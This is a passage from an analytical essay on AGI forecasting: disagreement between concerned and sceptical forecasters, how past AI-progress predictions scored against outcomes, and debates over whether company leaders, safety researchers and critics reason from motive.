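The two groups were much further apart on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never".

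A typical sceptic seems to expect at least 350 years between powerful AI and AI that runs the world. In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that AI might run short of useful training data. They also thought society might choose not to use powerful AI widely, or might find it too expensive. They gave this a 20% chance by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 4%. Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research and could act through computers and human helpers without waiting for robots.

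Some of the 405-year gap may come from the wording of the question. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether humans would count as displaced if they took the advice of AI systems that served them well, or slowly turned themselves into AIs. Some sceptics expected people and AI to merge gradually, which would make it hard to name a year in answer to the question.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups for their views on risk, not on timelines, so these results don't measure the dispute over AGI dates. Someone who expected harmless AGI in 2030 would have belonged with the sceptics. Two people can also both give powerful AI a 90% chance by 2100 even if one has a median of 2035 and the other 2075.

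The groups' answers to a question about economic growth suggest that their timelines did differ. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. The lowest estimate among the concerned participants was 15%, higher than the highest among the sceptics, 11.2%. But a forecaster can expect AGI well before 2070 and still doubt that businesses will adopt it fast enough to cause such growth.

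The groups also came closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters. These included AI halving the human population or making most people's lives miserable, as well as extinction. The medians were:

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| Disaster from 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| Disaster from 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
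| No such disaster by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree partly about timing, since the sceptics spread similar dangers over a much longer period. But much of the agreement comes from counting a wider range of disasters. Even for the period before 2100, the concerned group's median on this question is less than five times the sceptics' median, compared with more than 150 times for existential catastrophe. Few people would put much trust in a forecast for the year 3000, and many of the participants stressed how uncertain they were.

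### Worldview, selection or motive

Much of the argument was about matters that have little to do with AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group thought past rates of change were a poor guide to something so new, and took as their starting point that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

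One concerned participant noticed that both sides were using the same kind of reasoning in opposite directions. Suppose a sceptic thinks that five independent things must go wrong for humanity to die out, each with a 50% chance. The risk of extinction is then about 3%. If a concerned forecaster instead thinks that five independent things must go right for humanity to survive, each also with a 50% chance, the chance of survival is about 3% and the risk of extinction is about 97%. Both calculations are correct, but the forecasters disagree about which outcome should be the default.

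Forecasters who list the breakthroughs that AGI still needs will arrive at later dates than those who list the obstacles that would have to stop current progress.

Rosenberg and colleagues wondered whether "non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and argument, also kept the groups from agreeing, and cited Kunda's work on motivated reasoning. But they did not measure anyone's motives, and their results fit several explanations.

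The two groups trusted different people. Among the questions that resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates of the risk. The median sceptic would ignore the alignment researchers, so this question would probably widen the gap.

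People might well wait for their colleagues to change their minds first in order to protect their standing in the group. They might also wait because they assume that colleagues whose judgement they respect would change their minds only for a good reason. Rosenberg et al. think the second explanation is more likely, though they could not test it. Either way, Aumann's theorem requires each side to recognise the other as rational, and that condition was clearly not met.

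The concerned participants' updates are weak evidence against a simple professional motive. AI safety researchers have some reason to want the danger to look serious, yet all six concerned participants who changed their estimates lowered them. However, three did so because people had started to listen to warnings like theirs, which may have been welcome news.

The selection of participants explains part of the lack of convergence without motivated reasoning. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed, and recruited the sceptics from a tournament where months of argument had not made them very worried about AI. People who are easily persuaded were less likely to qualify. The results from these 22 people therefore can't show how a more ordinary group of forecasters would respond to eight weeks of discussion.

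On balance, differences in worldview are the explanation with the most direct support, because participants described them repeatedly in their own words. But people can also adopt a worldview because it suits them. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest checking whether the two groups treat long theoretical arguments the same way in other debates. If a sceptic distrusts such arguments on every subject, the distrust probably reflects a general view of evidence, but distrust limited to AI would be harder to explain that way.

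### What other adversaries reported

Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely report a conversion either. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Tetlock and Clark contacted 87 people from 18 projects, most of them in psychology and economics, and 29 people from 13 projects replied. About 34% said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer, such as that each theory held under different conditions.

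No one said the results favoured their opponent's view over their own, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. Isch and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning may survive even in a carefully controlled collaboration. They also point out that people whose theories did well may have been more willing to answer the survey. One arbiter, a neutral person who had helped run several projects, had never seen anyone change their mind completely, but thought the results had not justified a complete change.

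The true rate of persuasion could be lower than 34%, because everyone who replied had finished or nearly finished a project, and the researchers relied on respondents' memories of their own and their opponents' beliefs. Tetlock, who worked on both of the Forecasting Research Institute's projects, is also a long-standing advocate of the method.

These scientists had an advantage over AGI forecasters because they could design an experiment, run it and look at the result together. The participants in the AI project could agree only on questions that would take up to seven years to answer. In the meantime they had to judge each other's arguments, so it is less surprising that they barely changed their views.

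### Persuading newcomers

People new to the subject can change their minds much faster. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered Greg Kestin's objections for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13.

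Before and after the event, 89 people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies develop it largely unimpeded. Afterward, 54 people gave the same answer, 29 chose a higher range, and six chose a lower one. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger than it was.

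| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This is roughly what should happen if arguments are evidence, since an argument gives more information to someone who hasn't heard it before. It would also help explain why eight weeks of debate hardly moved people who had already spent months on the subject.

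But if the arguments had a lasting effect, people who already knew them well should have arrived with higher estimates than newcomers. Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the two groups before the event. The effect may wear off, or the newcomers may have been unusually worried already, since they chose to attend a talk with an alarming title.

Soares was also reporting the effect of his own talk, with no comparison group, and some listeners may have answered out of politeness. Kestin and Soares asked only about risk, so the event gives no direct evidence that a similar talk would change anyone's AGI timeline. They also did not test whether an equally good speaker on the other side could have moved the same newcomers down by 12 points.

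## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

Many forecasts of what AI would do by 2025 or 2026 can already be checked, unlike forecasts for 2100. They offer a partial test of whether motives bias predictions. If wishful thinking biases them, people who want AGI soon would predict faster progress than occurred, and people who want it late would predict slower progress.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes is only a partial test of motivated reasoning, because events can surprise everyone. Suppose a forecaster with no preference would predict a benchmark score of 20%, an enthusiast's hopes raise that to 30%, and the best model then scores 50%. The enthusiast's forecast is too low even though hope raised it. Comparing groups with different stakes is therefore more informative than looking at one group's errors alone.

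### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results of four AI tests:

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
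| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

AI experts and superforecasters both expected slower progress than occurred. The experts often have careers and money tied to AI, so if self-interest had dominated their forecasts, they should have overestimated progress. Superforecasters have less at stake in AI and underestimated it by more. The experts' stake may still have raised their forecasts, as it did for the enthusiast above, and brought them closer to the truth by luck, or they may have known more about AI.

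The same people made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times too high, and the experts' was 60 times too high.

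General enthusiasm for technology would explain only the climate forecasts, and general scepticism only the AI ones. A wish for a safer world, where clean energy gets cheap and AI develops slowly, would fit both. If that wish biased the forecasts, the people who fear AI most should have made the worst ones, because they should have it most strongly. But the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the correlation covers all 38 questions and could easily miss a bias on a handful of them.

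Experts also predicted more progress than superforecasters did in AI, hydrogen and carbon capture. This made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for the other two. They may have predicted more progress because they hoped their own fields would succeed, or people who believe in a technology may be more likely to become experts on it. Across all the questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

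The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, so much of the individual error went in different directions and cancelled out. Errors caused by a shared wish or a shared misreading of the trend would not cancel out.

### People with early and late timelines on the same questions

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* allowed a more direct comparison by scoring forecasts that 421 people made in a survey at the start of 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. A group with these views seemed especially likely to overestimate AI progress.

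| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
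| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Only one of the five benchmark forecasts was too high, and the revenue forecast was too low by almost half. But the group overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Some may have hoped or assumed that others would come to share their concern.

People who expected such machines by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected them later, but the two groups scored almost the same, with averages of −0.014 and +0.059 on a scale that ran from about −6 to 2. If there were no real difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. People with early timelines should have scored worse if hopes for early AGI had strongly distorted their forecasts, and there is no sign here that they did. But the comparison covered only one year and five related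 benchmarks, and it included few real sceptics, since 90% of the sample expected these machines by 2040.

Some errors look more like overconfidence than bias in one direction. Epoch AI let people add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 70% to 87% on each of the five benchmarks. In *Forecasting AI 2025 Update*, Carlini reports a worse case, in which he asked readers of his website for 90% ranges on a question about programming contests. Their ranges were so narrow that no outcome could have fallen within more than half of them. He found the same overconfidence among people who expected AGI and people who doubted it.

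### The record to late 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that AI would score 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% shortly after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The jump was less dramatic than it sounds, because 33% meant five of 15 problems. Earlier models had already solved three of the 15 between them, though none had solved more than one alone, according to a note beneath the post.

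In his October 2026 review, Todd concluded that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He has a stake in this conclusion, because in March 2025 he had published an argument that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and critics had accused him of believing company hype. He admits mistakes, but the main ones were forecasts that turned out too slow, and someone known for predicting early AGI loses little by saying he should have predicted even faster progress.

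The original data mostly support his main claims. He writes that most people expected AI to handle three-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026, and that it did so in April. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, above the public's forecast and slightly below the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

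Todd gives a LiveCodeBench Pro score of 53% by the end of 2025, not 33%. The benchmark's problems change over time, so the two scores may come from different sets of problems. Both are well above the panel's forecast of 14% and Todd's own forecast of 23%, which were for the end of 2026.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, however, because the 421 people in the 2025 survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Several months later, Todd forecast that the best score would be only 32% by the end of 2026. He reports that it had reached 94% by September of that year.

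Revenue also grew faster than superforecasters expected. Todd reports that they predicted OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own guess of $225 billion for AI companies by the end of the year may be too high.

The largest error may have been in mathematics. In December 2024, the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet fully checked it and may need years to do so. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

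Todd attributes his errors to uncertainty about the trend rather than to motive. AI had started to improve faster in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued. An older survey supports his explanation. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at forecasts of 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had made in 2016, and judged them "just right" overall. Since then, researchers have had much more to gain from exciting predictions, which should have led them to predict milestones too early. Instead they predicted them too late, as would be expected if AI progress sped up and researchers were slow to notice.

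### Company leaders and AI 2027

Company leaders are the group whose errors best fit a wish for early AGI. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions, of which five had been settled by September 2026. Four had failed, and each had put something too early:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2016 that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them.
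- Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, correctly bet that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

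Webmatrices' *The Rolling Six Months* (2026) quotes Amodei's March 2025 prediction that AI would write 90% of code in three to six months and essentially all of it in 12. He does not specify in the quotation whose code he meant, and a figure that was true inside an AI company could be far too high elsewhere.

Hinton's error shows that a forecast can be too early for reasons other than wishful thinking. The number of American radiologists grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, according to the AI Forecast Ledger. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026) quotes an interview from that June in which Hinton said cheaper readings had led hospitals to order more scans, so they still needed radiologists. He also said he had based his idea of the job on one former student, who disliked talking to people and only interpreted images. Hinton called the forecast "way early", which resembles the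 timing defence Tetlock's experts used, but he also identified two mistaken assumptions and gave up both.

Todd estimates that things company leaders expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. If so, their forecasts were too short by a factor of up to three, though still close enough to be useful. But the record doesn't show whether the error came from wishful thinking or strategic reporting, because it contains only what leaders said in public.

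Forecasters with no company to promote have also predicted progress too early. *2025 in AI predictions* records an anonymous enthusiast's forecast that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score the paper reports is 37.2%.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, was closer to events than most of these predictions. Todd reports that they later judged AI to have moved at 70–90% of the speed they described. At that speed, an event the scenario placed 24 months after publication would take 27 to 34 months. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario predicted. It gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

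These authors graded their own work, and someone else might have given different events more weight. Progress slightly slower than the scenario is also roughly what they should have expected, because they wrote it around their most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. They thought a long delay was more plausible than an equally large acceleration. The scenario could therefore be too fast even if they had no wish to see AGI early.

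### How forecasters changed their dates

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030 only months after publishing a scenario with 2027 in its title. In early 2026 he and two colleagues published an update, which 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists among its sources, and his dates moved earlier. The size of this second move is uncertain because the 2028 date given in the first section may not describe the same event as the 2030 one.

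His willingness to move his forecast later is evidence against a strong need to defend his scenario. His return to an earlier date could reflect faster progress in 2026, or relief at returning to a date he was known for. The two changes alone don't show which, and Augenblick and Rabin's movement test can't be used here because it applies to probabilities for a fixed question, not to dates.

The combined forecast on the website Metaculus for the date of the first general AI system has also moved both earlier and later. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* lists that forecast alongside a revised model from the *AI 2027* team. A combined forecast can change even if no forecaster changes their mind, because people join and leave.

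In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how quickly the computing power for training AI was growing, and when it would reach the amount AGI needs. She estimated that amount by combining five guesses, such as one based on the capacity of the human brain. Her forecast centred on the 2050s, but by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* praises most of her assumptions but judges the original date about twenty years too late. AGI hasn't arrived, so this judgement relies on what forecasters believe now. Still, she is a counterexample to the idea that people who worry about AI always exaggerate how close it is. She also came third among the 421 forecasters in the 2025 survey.

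The expert panel's question about AI's impact by 2040 gives better evidence about updating because the same people answered it twice. On its ten-point scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89 on average and experts from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters had also underestimated progress more on the tournament's AI questions, so they had more to correct, and they moved about twice as far. People who want to be accurate should update this way, though the question doesn't measure when they expect AGI.

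Forecasters can also overcorrect. At the end of 2024, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best reported score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24%. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast for the end of 2025 was about 30% too low before this result and about 10% too high after it. Todd made the opposite error by giving too little weight to the faster trend. Opposite errors about the same technology in the same year probably reflect ambiguous evidence as well as forecasters' hopes.

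### Do company leaders' dates recede?

Among company leaders, Musk has come closest to always predicting that AGI is a year or two away. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reports that in late 2024 he expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. During 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, he said that superintelligence might come that year and, if not, "next year for sure".

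As the section on experts in other fields showed, a forecaster can reasonably keep moving an AGI date back, but should become less confident in the theory behind it each time a predicted date passes without AGI. Anyone who still says "for sure" after a missed date has either barely lowered their confidence or never meant the phrase as a probability.

Amodei's record is harder to judge. In 2023 he told Patel that in two or three years AI might seem like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Gizmodo reports, he said he expected AI to be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The second date is later, but it is for a much more capable system. In March 2025, Anthropic told the American government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood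 Research doubts this forecast in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, but knows of no other AI company with an official AGI date. If early 2027 passes and Anthropic moves the date back for the same abilities without becoming less confident, that will strengthen the suspicion of motivated reasoning.

Webmatrices accuses Amodei of repeating the same six-month forecast in March 2025, October 2025 and January 2026. It describes that forecast as the automation of software engineering, but in March he was talking about writing code. Software engineers do more than write code, so a critic who treats the two forecasts as one will conclude that he kept pushing back the date, when he may not have.

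### What the scores can't settle

Most of the scored questions concern benchmarks, and people who forecast benchmarks well can still give very different dates for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree less about how fast scores will rise than about what rising scores mean. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. Todd says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output by 2026.

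The questions are also closely related. If the tournament's four AI results were independent, the experts' combined probability for all four would be about 65 times the superforecasters'. But a single surprise, such as language models learning to reason better than anyone expected, could have caused all four. If they count as one event, the ratio is only about 2.5, which is much weaker evidence that the experts understood AI better.

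Scorers influence the result by choosing which predictions to score. The AI Forecast Ledger collects the "loudest" predictions, which favours bold ones. Predictions of early dates also fail sooner. A prediction that AGI would arrive by 2025 has already failed, but a prediction of 2060 can't fail until AGI arrives or 2060 passes. A list of settled AGI predictions will therefore consist mostly of ones that were too early, even if just as many others turn out to be too late.

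People can draw opposite conclusions from the same record. Todd looks mainly at benchmarks and revenue, and concludes that people underestimated AI. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, looks at claims that AGI was near and calls them "widely off the mark". Both could be right, because AI can improve faster than most people expected even if AGI arrives later than the boldest forecasters predicted. Each has chosen the kind of evidence that makes his own past position look better.

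Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the underlying difficulty as slow feedback and a lack of good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, which the experts thought 9% likely and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the outcome only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did, which would be little evidence about which group understood AGI better.

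## Accusations of motivated reasoning in the AGI debate

Researchers can't yet use past forecasts to settle when AGI will arrive, so people on each side often try to explain the other side's beliefs by its motives. Critics say that company leaders want capital, safety researchers want importance and funding, academic sceptics want their own methods to win, and opponents of regulation want to protect profits. Such an accusation is useful evidence only if people with the alleged motive would act differently from people who honestly held the same belief.

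### Company leaders

Bold predictions about technology have raised money before. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram predicted that his team could simulate a human brain within ten years, and his Human Brain Project later won a large European grant. No such simulation existed by 2019. Japan launched an ambitious AI project in 1982, and American companies formed a joint research group in response. Some American computer scientists later said privately that colleagues had exaggerated the Japanese threat to win government support. AI companies have a similar incentive to tell investors that AGI is near.

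*The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, saying in May 2025 that Anthropic's Dario Amodei turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines. That October, Sacks accused the company of using "fear-mongering" to pursue regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit.

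A company leader who mainly wants to raise capital has reason to stress how soon AGI will arrive and how useful it will be, and to play down anything that might frighten investors. One who wants regulatory capture has reason to stress the dangers as well, and to favour rules that rivals would struggle to meet. Both would predict that AGI will arrive soon, and so would an honest optimist, so company leaders' tendency to predict progress too early can't show which explanation is right.

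Amodei has replied to both charges. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), he said he was speaking more forcefully because powerful systems were getting closer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he co-founded Anthropic. The company's commercial interests can't explain why he first held these views, though they might help explain why he still holds them.

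Amodei also has a motive that his critics rarely mention. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived cancer. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone with that history might well hope for early AGI, but wishful thinking alone would not lead him to ask the industry to slow down, as he does in the same essay.

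### Calls for a slower pace

Amodei published the essay in September 2026, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. He argued that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. According to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, observers speculated that the bankers handling the IPO might lower the company's valuation or postpone the listing. A leader who cared only about capital would have had good reason to wait until after the IPO to publish.

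However, warning that a product is too powerful can also advertise it. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing for the share sale. Anthropic later listed at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and nobody can know what investors would have paid if Amodei had said nothing.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* offers another strategic explanation. AI companies lose money partly because each must keep spending to avoid falling behind. If they all slowed down, they could spend less without being overtaken. Costly regulations would also keep new companies out. On this theory, a company would not slow down alone but would ask for rules that bind everyone.

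At first, events matched that prediction. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted in September that no company had named a model it would delay. Vance, the American vice president, said the requests for regulation came across as "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Anthropic then slowed down alone. Lotz (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, that the company had delayed training its next model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, and Amodei's statement that no incident had caused it. Google had released four new models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

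Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a rival were three months behind, the delay would halve Anthropic's lead. Such a delay is evidence against the simplest version of the cartel theory, but a calculating company might accept a short delay to win a law that restrained its rivals for years. Anthropic also describes its voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

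The proposed law would cover only companies at the frontier. That weakens the charge that Amodei wants to burden small startups, though a startup that reached the frontier would have to comply too. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objected that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out.

Other leaders gave up less by supporting Amodei. Sam Altman agreed with him and said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because of safety concerns, but Hindustan Times notes that OpenAI had already suggested it would not be ready to do so until the following year. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* quotes Elon Musk's full response, "Dario is right", and reports that his company xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its own work.

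In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company in the short term, and sometimes doesn't. That seems fair, and a purely cynical or purely admiring account of the company wouldn't explain both kinds of decision.

Sacrifices like the training delay help distinguish sincere beliefs from strategic reporting, because people rarely make sacrifices for a belief they don't hold. But such sacrifices can't rule out motivated reasoning. Someone who has come to believe AGI is near because it makes their work seem important will also make sacrifices for that belief.

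### Safety researchers

Critics of AI safety research often point to its funders. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom*, writes that Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, helps fund a centre that places journalists who cover AI in major newsrooms. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) goes further and calls the AI safety industry a creature of Amodei and his associates. These connections are a reason to ask who checks the researchers' work, but they don't show that the researchers' forecasts are wrong.

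A more careful version of the charge comes from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of AI safety research. Effective altruists often start with strong views about the answer, get little feedback and hear mostly from people who agree with them. People who doubt that AI safety research is valuable also seldom take jobs in it. Those who work in the field could therefore exaggerate its importance even if nobody lied.

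For example, a company once paid a consultant well to analyse whether its new medical device was worth the cost. About ten years later, he reread his work and saw that he had slightly favoured the device at almost every step. He had felt objective at the time, and reviewers had not noticed the bias because each estimate was reasonable on its own.

The same could happen in a model of AGI timelines. If a forecaster multiplies ten estimates together and each is 7% too high, the result is almost twice what it should be.

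If safety researchers' work is biased in this way, outsiders who check it should usually find that AGI is further off or less dangerous than the researchers claimed. The best-known examples of such corrections come from charity evaluations, where closer checks lowered some claimed benefits. Critics chose those examples, and nobody has checked a representative sample of AGI forecasts in the same way.

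The earlier forecasting evidence doesn't suggest a strong bias towards early dates. People with early timelines predicted 2025 about as accurately as everyone else, and none of the concerned participants in the eight-week debate raised their estimate of the danger.

A wish to feel important doesn't clearly lead researchers to predict the earliest dates. For example, a researcher seeking money for a ten-year project would prefer AGI to be close enough for the project to matter, but not so close that it arrives before the project is finished.

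*Motivation gaps*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the AGI debate to arguments over religion. Most atheists have better things to do than campaign against religion, so those who do campaign tend to have a grievance or a strong belief that religion does harm. Similarly, people who think AGI is distant will usually ignore the subject instead of writing about it. Safety researchers may therefore meet few calm sceptics and conclude that sceptics in general are hostile.

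### Academic critics of AI

AI researchers questioned their critics' motives long before language models existed. In a 1965 paper published by the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that the methods then in use would not produce human-level intelligence. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, accused him of playing politics by attaching RAND's prestige to his ideas. Dreyfus recalled that MIT colleagues who worked on AI didn't dare to be seen having lunch with him.

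If Dreyfus wanted prestige, he pursued it in a way that harmed him. Simon's accusation was also irrelevant to whether the methods would work, and those methods did not produce human-level intelligence.

A more common charge today is that critics of language models want to promote their own research. Gary Marcus, for example, has long argued that AI needs other techniques alongside deep learning, the method behind today's models. His standing would probably rise if researchers adopted those techniques.

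But AI researchers encourage critics to have such an interest. When Marcus publicised his criticisms in 2018, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, replied that he and others had been saying the same for a long time and were trying to do something about it. Another researcher asked Marcus for concrete solutions. If AI researchers take critics seriously only when they offer an alternative, every critic they listen to will have one to promote. Opponents can then accuse these critics of criticising language models in order to promote their alternatives.

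If Marcus were mainly defending his own approach, we would expect him to keep finding reasons to reject language models however much they improved. His record is mixed. In 2012 he called deep learning important but only part of what AI needed, a claim that better models don't refute by themselves. His dismissal of rapid progress in mathematics will look worse if OpenAI's claimed solution holds up. A list, written in advance, of abilities that would change his mind would be a much better test than the reasons he gives after each new model.

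The caution that academics learned from the AI winters could also protect their funding. In 1973 a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill led a British research council to cut its support for AI. If protecting funding is a strong motive, academics should become less cautious when money is plentiful. AI researchers' median forecast dates did move much earlier between 2016 and 2024, as investment grew, but AI also improved greatly in those years, which would lead an honest forecaster to predict earlier dates too.

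### Opponents of regulation

From the 1950s, tobacco companies tried to delay regulation by promoting doubt about whether smoking causes cancer, and fossil fuel companies later did much the same about climate change. AI companies could use this strategy too, by paying for research that makes AGI seem distant or harmless.

In 2018 there were only hints of this. Two senior figures at technology companies, Eric Schmidt and Mark Zuckerberg, had publicly dismissed fears about superintelligence. But no company was running a major campaign, and a survey of 45 AGI projects found only two that dismissed the risks.

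By 2026 several leaders of large AI companies were saying that powerful AI was both near and dangerous, whereas the tobacco comparison predicts that they would cast doubt on the risks. Companies could still do so if a law seriously threatened their profits, and some may quietly fund such doubts while their leaders express concern in public.

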